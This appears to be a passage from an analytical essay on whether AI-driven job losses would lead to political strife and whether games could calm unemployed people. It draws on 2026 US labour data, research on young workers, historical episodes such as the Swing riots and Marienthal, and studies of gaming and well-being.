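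In the middle scenario, where AI can do half of all knowledge work, the same calculation gives owners only about $2.5 trillion more, less than the payments would cost. AI's gains would therefore cover a basic income of this size in roughly the circumstances for which Anthropic reserves it. If job losses came without the boom, governments would struggle to raise the money just when they most needed it. The framework acknowledges this problem and suggests that governments would then have to rely on regulation and existing budgets.

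Anthropic's own spending so far is for research. It has pledged $200 million, enough to fund the $1,000 payments for about half an hour. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the money would support trials and evaluations of promising policies.

### Objections to the remedies

If McCrory is right about the near future, most of these policies would solve a problem that doesn't exist. Anthropic replies that the expensive ones wait for high unemployment, while better statistics and faster benefit systems would be useful anyway. That reply works well for UBI but less well for capital accounts, which cost money from the start and would go to people who might never lose their jobs. Supporters of the accounts have to defend them as a way to spread wealth even if employment holds up. Trammell and Ho (2026) supply part of that defence in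 *Controlling the capital after AGI*, where they point out that if a larger share of income goes to owners, inequality could grow sharply even if many well-paid jobs remain.

The unemployment rate is also a poor warning sign of the worst case. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so those who give up looking are no longer counted. In a long crisis many people might give up, and the rate could level off or fall while the number without work kept rising. Anthropic sensibly wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income as well, but it doesn't specify what levels should trigger a response.

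Some of the early policies could get in the way of the later ones. Wage insurance and retention credits help people by keeping their income tied to a job. That is reasonable in a temporary shock, but if most jobs are never coming back, it delays the search for another way to support people. Anthropic recognises this conflict and expects to phase out some of the measures if the jobs don't return. But nobody will know at the start whether a shock is temporary, and workers and companies that receive a subsidy will resist losing it.

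Critics also question Amodei's motives, because employers who hear him warn that AI will replace half of junior office workers also hear how capable his product is. He answered in the Axios interview that sceptics should ask "what if they're right?" That is a reason to prepare for job losses, but it doesn't make his warning more credible. His proposals to tax his own company and people like himself are better evidence of his sincerity, though the taxes would cost him a great deal only if governments adopted them.

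### Income, time and political power

Unlike games, these policies would give people money and, in the case of capital accounts, something to own. Ownership has an advantage over a monthly payment because assets can grow in value with the companies that replaced the workers. Others are pursuing the same idea on a larger scale. Huamani reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies.

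In the June essay, Amodei calls meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than economic support, but he leaves them to society as a whole because he doubts that policy can address them directly. He thinks government can only buy time by slowing job losses and supporting people. His examples of a good life without economic value are now chess, Go and mountain climbing, which people still love although machines can do all of them better. These are similar to the videogames he mentioned in 2024, and he again presents them as activities worth choosing, not as a way to keep order.

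He has also warned of something like what critics took him to be suggesting. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks whether most people could end up "addicted" to AI interactions, or let AI systems direct their every move, so that they lived well but without freedom or pride in what they had done. He doesn't mention games there, but these worries are hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the unemployed quiet with an addictive simulation.

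The remedies do least to address the loss of political power. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and he wrote in January that its implicit social contract might stop working if that leverage disappeared. A basic income would not restore it. Workers can cost employers money by striking, but people who live on a government payment have no comparable way to apply pressure, and a later government could cut the payment. Capital accounts would be somewhat harder to take away, though a small shareholder has little influence over a company. People could still vote, and Amodei's plan relies on governments continuing to respond to voters after the economy no longer needs their work.

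## Whether AI job losses lead to political strife

Amodei's suggestion assumed that AI would put very large numbers of people out of work and that political strife would follow. As of the end of 2026, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, although it may be making it harder for young people to find a first job. Researchers have long studied whether joblessness leads to strife, and have found responses ranging from riots to apathy.

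### US unemployment at the end of 2026

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. It was 4.6% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same year, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to the 6.9 million reported in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Since May 2025, when Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20%, the rate has moved away from that range.

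The November report also showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey writes that unemployment fell for "the wrong reason", because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by 178,000 in a month and by a million in a year. If those people had given up looking for work because of AI, the unemployment rate would understate AI's effect on jobs.

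Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the labour force probably didn't shrink over the year. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, so comparing one November with the next mixes two population counts. An experimental series that corrects for this shows the labour force growing by 337,000. The share of people of prime working age who have a job also held steady in November, at 80.7%. That share should have fallen if AI were driving many of them out of the labour market.

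Berger attributes the weak job growth to a shortage of new workers, which he links to immigration policy. When few people join the labour force, the economy needs to add only a few tens of thousands of jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, and an occasional month of job losses is normal. The loss of 6,000 jobs is also far below the change of about 122,000 that the Bureau treats as statistically significant. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation, not to AI.

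Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a count by the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country where 163 million people have jobs. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so for now AI may be creating more jobs in construction than companies say it has eliminated elsewhere.

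The layoff count could be wrong in either direction. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting staff because of AI, while another may replace people with AI and not disclose it. The count also leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, where economists have found the clearest signs of change.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for those signs in records from ADP, a payroll provider, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up the work.

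Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

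Even a shortfall this large barely affects total employment, because it falls on so few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the most exposed occupations when ChatGPT came out. Even if every missing job were a real loss, the total would be little more than 1% of the jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew 6% in that time.

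The young people who miss out may also never appear in the unemployment figures. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, because any paid work in the survey week is enough. If she goes back to university and stops looking for work, she isn't counted in the labour force.

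It is harder to tell how much of the gap AI caused. In the main sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who went to college halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records.

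Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, since language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their most persuasive evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work with it. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

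Evidence from other countries is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other studies that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as one would otherwise expect. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), whose title means that remote workers are the first to lose their jobs to AI, therefore misdescribes what happened, because firms hired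 fewer newcomers and fewer of their existing staff left.

The main counterexample is Canada, where Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that anyone who studies only the exposed jobs could blame AI for a generally weak market for new workers. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that economists cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms have adopted it on a large scale.

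### How many people 10% or 20% would be

Small changes among young workers are very far from the mass unemployment Amodei has warned about. In October 2026 the US labour force was about 170.7 million people. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million would be out of work, and at 20%, about 34 million. The table compares these numbers with the worst months or years on record. The figure for 1933 is a later estimate, because the government did not yet run a monthly survey.

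| Moment | Unemployment rate | People unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | about 25% | about 13 million |
| Late 1982 | 10.8% | 12 million |
| October 2009 | 10.0% | 15 million |
| April 2020 | 14.8% | 23 million |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 6.9 million |
| Lower end of Amodei's range | 10% | 17 million |
| Upper end of Amodei's range | 20% | 34 million |

US unemployment reached 10%, the low end of the range, in 1982 and 2009. The 2009 recession was deep, and millions of people lost their homes, but the political system survived. Unemployment has not reached 20%, the high end, since the 1930s. Because the population has grown, 20% unemployment now would leave more than twice as many people without work as the Great Depression did at its worst.

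The number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million in three and a half years for unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, the latest date Amodei's original forecast allows. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI over a period of the same length. The pace of layoffs would have to increase about fiftyfold, or more if some of the people who lost jobs found new ones. Amodei expects AI's abilities to grow quickly enough to make past figures a poor guide, so this comparison doesn't refute his forecast.

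A large number of jobs exposed to AI is not enough to cause political strife. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a study for the UN's International Labour Organization, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) estimated that a quarter of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category. They expected AI to change most of the other exposed jobs rather than eliminate them.

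### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

If mass unemployment did come, the closest precedent for what Amodei feared is the riots that spread across the English countryside in 1830. Farm labourers had traditionally spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of the harvested crop by hand. Threshing machines took this work away when there was little else to do. In about 3,000 incidents, labourers burned barns, smashed machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary leader, "Captain Swing". The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

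Historians had also blamed the riots on bad harvests, stingy poor relief and the fencing-off of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines themselves mattered. No census of the machines exists, so they searched newspapers from 66 English and Welsh towns for farm-sale advertisements that listed one. About 26% of parishes with such an advertisement had a riot, compared with about 14% of the others.

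That comparison alone can't show that machines caused riots. Farmers might, for example, have bought them in places where labourers were already troublesome. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared places with different soil. Early threshing machines worked best on wheat, so farmers with good wheat soil had more reason to buy one, whatever their labourers were like. Places with such soil had more machines and more riots. The argument depends on wheat soil having no other connection with unrest, which is debatable, since wheat-growing areas also tended to have low wages and long spells without work. But the link with machines was stronger for attacks in which labourers broke machines than for riots in general, which supports the view that machines caused unrest.

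Caprettini and Voth found that machines were less likely to lead to riots near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. Farm labourers couldn't vote, so rioting was one of the very few ways they could put pressure on anyone. The riots had some success. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck found that English constituencies near the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act a year later.

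Unlike these labourers, Americans who lose work to AI could vote, and most would have some claim to unemployment benefits. They would also have more trouble finding and breaking the machines that replaced them. A threshing machine stood in a barn that everyone in the village knew, whereas the computers that replace a copywriter in Ohio may be in another state and serve millions of other customers.

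### Robots and the radical right

In modern democracies, people who lose from automation have mostly responded through their votes. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) is a study of voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

Measuring people's exposure to robots by their current jobs would miss those who had lost most, a problem that also affects research on AI. If a robot replaces a welder and he becomes a security guard, a survey will record him as a guard, in a job that robots do not threaten. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before the robots arrived, given characteristics such as age, education and region. They combined these estimates with measures of how easily machines could do the work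 in those occupations and how quickly each country was installing robots.

People with greater exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration, worries about status, traditional values and globalisation. They also showed more signs of economic distress and dissatisfaction with politics. Comparisons between regions hid much of this, because one region can contain both winners and losers.

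In *Political machinery: did robots swing the 2016 US presidential election?*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) similarly found that support for Donald Trump rose more in parts of the United States with more industrial robots. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the number of robots had not grown in the years before the election. Those states were so close that even a small influence on voters could have decided them.

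Neither case involved mass unemployment. Many of the voters had jobs, but the jobs were worse than they might have expected, or they feared losing them. Robots could therefore change elections without causing the crisis Amodei had in mind. Angry voters also turned to parties that campaigned mainly against immigration, not robots.

That mismatch makes the politics of automation hard to predict. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) ran three survey experiments in which she told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. This persuaded them that automation threatened American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job, and the experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people who learn what is happening to their work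 will automatically demand a particular response.

### Resignation in Marienthal

*Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (The Unemployed of Marienthal), published by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel in 1933, is the best-known study of a community without work, and it found very little strife. Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on a textile factory, which closed around the start of the Great Depression. By the time the researchers arrived in 1931, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work.

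The team kept a file on every family, collected diaries of how people spent the day, read school essays and timed how fast villagers walked down the main street. The villagers did less of almost everything, though the team had expected them to use some of all their free time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men in particular drifted through the day and had trouble saying afterwards what they had done.

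Political activity also declined. The village had been strongly socialist, but the local Social Democratic party lost about a third of its members. Subscriptions to the party's serious newspaper fell by 60%, although the unemployed could get it cheaply. Subscriptions to a more entertaining paper from the same publisher fell by only 27%. The researchers classed about seven in ten families as resigned, meaning that they kept their homes and children in order but had given up making plans. Just under a quarter were still "unbroken", and the rest were in despair or had stopped trying.

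A single village can't show how a country of 340 million people would react. Everyone there also lost the same job at once, and the people who might have organised a protest had no employer left to strike against. But a later study, *Injury to Insult* (Schlozman and Verba, 1979), surveyed Americans during the high unemployment of the mid-1970s and also found that losing a job caused hardship but rarely made people radical or politically active.

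In contrast to Marienthal, Germany in the same period saw political upheaval as unemployment soared and the Nazis came to power. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that unemployment and the Nazis' rise were less directly connected than this suggests. Unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most from people whom the Depression had made poorer but who were unlikely to become unemployed, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people. Mass joblessness can apparently destabilise a country through its effects on those who still have work, while many of the jobless withdraw.

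People seem most likely to fight when they are about to lose something or have just lost it, which may help explain why English labourers rioted in 1830 while the villagers of Marienthal became apathetic. The labourers rioted at the start of winter, when they still hoped to get their threshing work back, and they knew which machines to break. The villagers had been out of work for a year or more, and nobody was going to reopen the factory.

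### Anger about AI in 2025 and 2026

Fear of losing work to AI is already widespread. According to DG Trésor, 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk, and Pew's September survey found similar expectations in most of the countries it covered. These polls measure expectations, which have so far been much worse than the actual effect on employment.

In the clearest recent case of strife over automation, the workers still had jobs. About 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and over machines that could replace them. They won a large pay rise straight away, and in January 2025 their union reached a deal that also restricted automation. They used their union and their ability to disrupt the country's trade before the machines arrived. Young people who never got a first office job have no union or similar leverage,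 and most of them don't know one another.

Much of the present anger at AI companies has little to do with unemployment. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, but they could have come for many reasons, and Stan's report does not connect them with lost jobs. Wilkins gave retirement savings, not jobs, as an example of something worth marching about. The employees Mills interviewed for Axios worried that nobody could control the newest models.

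The same caution applies to the midterm elections of November 2026. Wilkins says anger at big technology companies played a key role. The Democrats won, and Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried the victory would slow the construction of data centres. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, and building one brings work to the area. Voters also had an economic grievance that can be explained without AI. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose about 3.7%, so the average worker became slightly poorer. With unemployment at about 4%, at most a small share of voters can have been out of work themselves.

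These different complaints could still combine. A candidate who campaigns against AI companies can appeal to a parent whose daughter cannot find a job, a neighbour of a data centre and someone who fears human extinction, without deciding which of them is right. So AI could become a major political issue long before it causes high unemployment.

### Which kind of strife is likely

If AI removes jobs gradually, people will most likely fight over it through elections, strikes and regulation, with those who still have work playing the largest part. Evidence from robots, the dockworkers' strike and Germany in the early 1930s suggests this. In Germany, the same kind of politics helped to end a democracy, so such strife can be very serious even if nobody riots.

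Riots by unemployed people are less likely, but they would become more likely if jobs disappeared quickly. If a whole industry dismissed its staff within months, many people would be angry at the same time and would still hope to reverse the decision. The risk would also depend on whether they could find other work, as labourers near the manufacturing towns could in 1830. Amodei's argument that AI will take over most mental work at once is worrying for this reason, since an accountant or a translator would have fewer other jobs to move to than a thresher near Manchester did.

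Government support probably matters as much as the number of people out of work. When unemployment peaked in April 2020, Congress had already added $600 a week to ordinary unemployment benefits, and many people received more than they had earned. The huge protests that summer were about the police killing of George Floyd, not unemployment. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020), which covers 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008, found more demonstrations, riots and other unrest when governments cut spending. If an AI slump reduced tax revenue, a government that responded by cutting benefits would be taking a particularly large risk.

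The people whom AI is affecting first are young, and many have degrees, so they may also be more inclined to protest than the villagers of Marienthal. *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) argued that the uprisings of 2011 followed decades in which Arab countries educated many more people without creating suitable jobs for them. Those people lived under governments they couldn't vote out, so the comparison is imperfect. But educated people are usually more politically active than others, and have more reason to feel that somebody has broken a promise to them.

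The fear of strife may still be reasonable, but Amodei's remedy, as the Journal described it, seems to have been aimed at the wrong people. People who have been out of work for a long time might be too discouraged to cause much political trouble, while workers who fear losing their jobs next year would have less free time for games and a stronger reason to vote, strike or march.

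## Whether games calm people who are out of work

Nobody appears to have tested whether giving games to unemployed people makes them less likely to protest, riot or vote for a radical party. Researchers have studied parts of the question, such as how young men without jobs spend their time, whether a new console makes its owner happier, and how television entertainment affected politics in East Germany and Italy.

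Games could reduce strife in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Route | How games would reduce strife | What researchers would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Players have fewer hours left for protest | People who lose their jobs spend much of the extra time on games, and do less politically as a result |
| Mood | Players are less distressed, and so less angry | Games cheer up unemployed people in particular, and people in a better mood protest less |
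| Purpose | Games replace the goals, company and status of a job | Unemployed players regain what they lost and stop resenting the loss |
| Attention | Players lose interest in politics | Political interest, voting or protest falls where people have more entertainment |

### Young men, games and working hours

The best-known research on games and work is about how people spend their time. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues asked whether better games had led young American men to work less, using a government survey in which people record everything they did the previous day. Between 2004–7 and 2014–17, men aged 21 to 30 cut their paid work by 1.8 hours a week and increased their recreational computer use by 2.7 hours. Games made up 1.8 hours of that increase, and the rest was mostly social media, browsing and chatting.

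These figures could mean that games drew men away from work, or that men who couldn't find work played games to fill the time. To separate the two, Aguiar and his co-authors estimated how people divide extra free time. They compared groups of men whose leisure had changed by different amounts, for example because the 2008–9 recession hit some states and industries harder than others. When young men's total leisure rose by 1%, their computer time rose by about 2.5%, television by 1.2%, sleeping, eating and personal care by 0.8%, and socialising by 0.5%. The researchers call an activity that grows faster than total leisure a "leisure luxury".

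They then worked out how much computer time would have grown if games had stayed the same. Young men's time on sleep, meals and personal care, which the researchers assumed had not become more enjoyable, rose by 6.7%. Computer time responds to extra leisure about 3.3 times as strongly as those activities do, so it would have risen by 22%. It rose by 60%, and they attributed the remaining 38 percentage points to better games and computers.

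In their model, this improvement made young men's free time 2.5% more valuable to them, which has the same effect on the decision to work as a 2.5% pay cut. Based on other economists' estimates of how people respond to pay, a cut of that size reduces hours worked by about 2.2%, or roughly 50 minutes a week. That is nearly half of the fall in young men's working hours over the period.

The result depends on the model's assumptions, and other reasonable values give a fall of between 1.5% and 5.2%. Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed the possible causes of falling employment in the United States. They thought trade and robots mattered most and judged the evidence on leisure technology too preliminary for a clear conclusion. In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (2019), the economist Gray Kimbrough pointed to changing social norms. If gaming simply became more acceptable for adults, men may have switched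 from television to games without valuing their free time more, and the model would overstate the effect on work.

Aguiar and colleagues found that on days with major sports broadcasts, people watched about 11 more minutes of television but did not measurably cut their computer time, so television and computer use don't seem to be close substitutes from one day to the next. This is weaker evidence about habits that change over a decade.

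Even if the estimate is right, it describes people choosing to work slightly less, whereas Amodei was imagining people whose employers no longer needed them. By the same method, games account for only about a tenth of the fall in young men's working hours during the 2008–9 recession. A man who turns down a dull job to play games has little reason to riot, but losing a job he wanted would leave him with a grievance however good the games were.

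### Whether games use up the time for protest

The survey is more useful on men who had no job, whether or not they wanted one. Their recreational computer use rose from 5.4 hours a week in 2004–7 to 12 hours in 2014–17, more than the 6.8 hours they then spent socialising. So games and related pastimes take up a growing part of life without work.

Games still leave plenty of time for other things. The published averages imply that young men without jobs had around 84 hours of leisure a week in 2014–17, including sleep beyond a basic minimum, and spent about a seventh of it on computers. Someone with that much free time can play every day and still join a march, which takes an afternoon, or vote, which usually takes less.

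There is also little sign that games replaced political activity. Young men as a whole watched 1.6 fewer hours of television a week. Their time spent socialising, a category that includes civic and religious activities, fell by only 0.2 hours, too little to distinguish from no change. Young men spend little time on politics, so a survey like this could miss a small decline, but it provides no evidence that gaming caused one.

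People who lose work also turn to other activities more than to games. In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis found that about half of the lost working hours went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% to housework and similar tasks. Job searching took up between 2% and 6%. Their data end in 2010, and games have improved since, but television was already a cheap and absorbing way for Americans to pass the time.

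Entertainment can reduce violence for an evening. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared weekends when violent films drew large audiences with weekends when they did not. For each additional million viewers, violent crime fell by a little over 1% during the evening, and by more after midnight. They attribute this to young men sitting in a cinema when they might otherwise have got drunk and started a fight. A popular game might similarly reduce spontaneous disorder on the night of its release. It would probably do less to prevent organised protest, because people who care about a cause can protest on another day.

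### The Japanese console lotteries

The best evidence on mood comes from Japan, where shops ran short of games consoles during the pandemic and held lotteries to decide who could buy one. The lotteries gave researchers something close to an experiment, because winners and losers had both wanted a console. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69. Of these, 8,192 had entered a lottery, 1,773 for a Nintendo Switch and 6,419 for a PlayStation 5.

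Winners played about half an hour more a day than losers and were less distressed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in the sample differ from one another. Owning a console has a larger effect than winning because some winners didn't buy one and some losers got one elsewhere.

| Effect | Nintendo Switch | PlayStation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a lottery: fall in distress | 0.16–0.18 | 0.07–0.08 |
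| Owning the console: fall in distress | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Winning a lottery: rise in life satisfaction | no figure given | 0.15–0.18 |
| Owning the console: rise in life satisfaction | no figure given | 0.23 |

For comparison, *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009), which combined hundreds of studies, found that unemployed people's mental health was about half a standard deviation worse than that of people with jobs. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. Winning a Switch lottery reduced distress by about a third of the half-standard-deviation gap, and winning a PlayStation lottery by about a sixth. These benefits are substantial for a product that costs a few hundred dollars. Egami and colleagues also found a larger effect among the most distressed people, which is encouraging if the aim is to help people who have lost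 their jobs.

These figures may not apply directly to the unemployed. Only 568 of the lottery entrants, or 7%, were unemployed. More than a third were "hardcore" gamers, who would probably enjoy a console more than most people. The winners got their consoles during a pandemic, when many other pastimes were unavailable. Some of the difference between winners and losers could also come from the disappointment of losing. The benefits varied between groups too. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the PlayStation helped adults and men most, while the Switch was better for minors.

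The most important limit for Amodei's idea is that games improved mood less as people played more. Playing for over three hours a day helped less than playing for a shorter time, and somebody who replaced a 40-hour working week with games would play for nearly six hours every day.

### Hours of play and well-being

Studies of people who already play find that additional hours make little difference to their well-being. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined publishers' playing records for 38,935 adults across seven games, including *Animal Crossing* and *Gran Turismo Sport*, with three surveys of the players over six weeks. The records are more reliable than players' own estimates because people are bad at remembering how long they have played.

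An extra hour of play a day changed players' mood over the following two weeks by between −0.09 and +0.16 points on a 13-point scale, which is practically nothing. For any game, at most 3% of the people the publishers invited took part, and those harmed by gaming may have been less willing to answer. The study could also have missed effects that faded within days or built up over years.

A smaller study from 2025 came to a similar conclusion. In *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being in casual adult Nintendo players*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues matched the survey answers of 703 American adults to records of their play. Those who thought games added something to their lives reported better well-being, perhaps partly because happy people think more highly of their hobbies. The number of hours people played did not predict their well-being.

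The Japanese result is compatible with these two. It used lotteries to compare people who got a console they wanted with people who did not, whereas the other studies compared larger and smaller amounts of play among people who already had games. Having games available may improve life a little, with most of the benefit coming from the first hour or two of play a day. Many people who lose their jobs to AI would already own a console or a phone, so they would have had that benefit before they became unemployed.

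### When gaming becomes a problem

The World Health Organization recognises "gaming disorder", in which a person loses control of their gaming and keeps putting it ahead of the rest of life despite serious harm, normally for at least a year. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that the disorder affects about 3% of people, or 2% counting only the studies with the best samples.

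It is hard to tell whether unemployment makes this more likely. The American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria for a similar condition include risking or losing a job because of games. A survey that uses these criteria will tend to find more problem gamers among people without work, even if unemployment never leads anyone to play too much. It is also plausible that unemployment does lead some people to play too much, since someone without a job has more free hours and fewer reasons to stop.

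Another criterion is playing to escape a bad mood. A diagnosis requires at least five of the nine criteria, and plenty of people play after a bad day without coming to harm. But a policy of using games to relieve the misery of unemployment would encourage people to play for a reason that psychiatrists treat as a warning sign.

### Whether happier people cause less trouble

Even if games made unemployed people feel better, political strife would fall only if their distress had been causing it. The villagers of Marienthal became too discouraged even for party politics, which suggests that distress can reduce strife instead. Cheering such people up might give them the energy to organise. Helping unemployed people is therefore different from calming them, and a government that wanted calm above all might do better to leave them unhappy.

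People can also enjoy their days and still have a grievance. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during each part of the previous day. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, yet their average day was about as pleasant, because while others worked, they did things that were more enjoyable than working. Games could make those days even more pleasant. But people probably vote or march because of what they think about their situation as a whole, and the unemployed were still dissatisfied with theirs.

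### Purpose and status

Marie Jahoda, one of the researchers who studied Marienthal, later argued that a job provides five things besides pay. It structures the day, puts people in contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Games can supply some of these. An online team that meets at eight every evening to attempt a difficult battle gives its members a timetable, company and a common goal, and its best player has a reputation within the group.

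Vuorre and colleagues measured experiences such as feeling capable, free to make choices and connected to others. Their results suggest that a player's reasons for playing matter more than the time spent, and earlier research had found that people who play because they enjoy it do better than people who feel they have to. Some critics on social media proposed paying the unemployed to play, but payment could turn a pastime into an obligation and remove part of what made it good for them.

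It is harder for a game to give players status in the wider world. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their daily routines hardly changed. This is probably because society expects people of working age to have a job, but not pensioners. If so, unemployment hurts partly because people fail to meet others' expectations, and a high rank in *World of Warcraft* won't change what the neighbours think. Mass unemployment might, because people feel less like failures when many of their neighbours are also out of work.

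Researchers could test whether games replace the sense of purpose a job gives by extending an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues gave some refugees simple paid work and gave others the same amount of money without requiring work. Those who worked had clearly better mental health, and many said they would keep working without pay. No trial seems to have added a third group that received the money and a good game, which would show whether play can provide the same benefit.

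### West German television in East Germany

The strongest evidence that entertainment can make people more accepting of their government comes from communist East Germany. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden, in the south-east, mostly could not because of hills and distance. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this accident of geography to analyse a secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–9. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

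Kern and Hainmueller found that watching the broadcasts raised people's agreement with statements supporting the regime, such as feeling closely attached to East Germany, by about a fifth to a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. They put the average increase at 11–15%. Western governments had generally expected such broadcasts to undermine communism. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed no difference, probably because people who already disliked the regime were keener to watch.

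They considered two explanations. West German programmes might have put viewers off capitalism by showing its crime and unemployment, or might have offered an escape from a dull life. Viewers felt less attached to West Germany, which fits the first explanation, but the effect was small and uncertain. Viewers were much more satisfied with what they could do in their free time, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, so escape was probably the main cause.

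Applications to leave East Germany, which put applicants' jobs at risk, fitted the survey. In the parts of the Dresden district without West German television, about 6 people per 1,000 applied each year, compared with fewer than 3 per 1,000 in the parts with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. The officials were arguing for permission to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The national leadership was persuaded enough to legalise almost all private dishes in August 1988.

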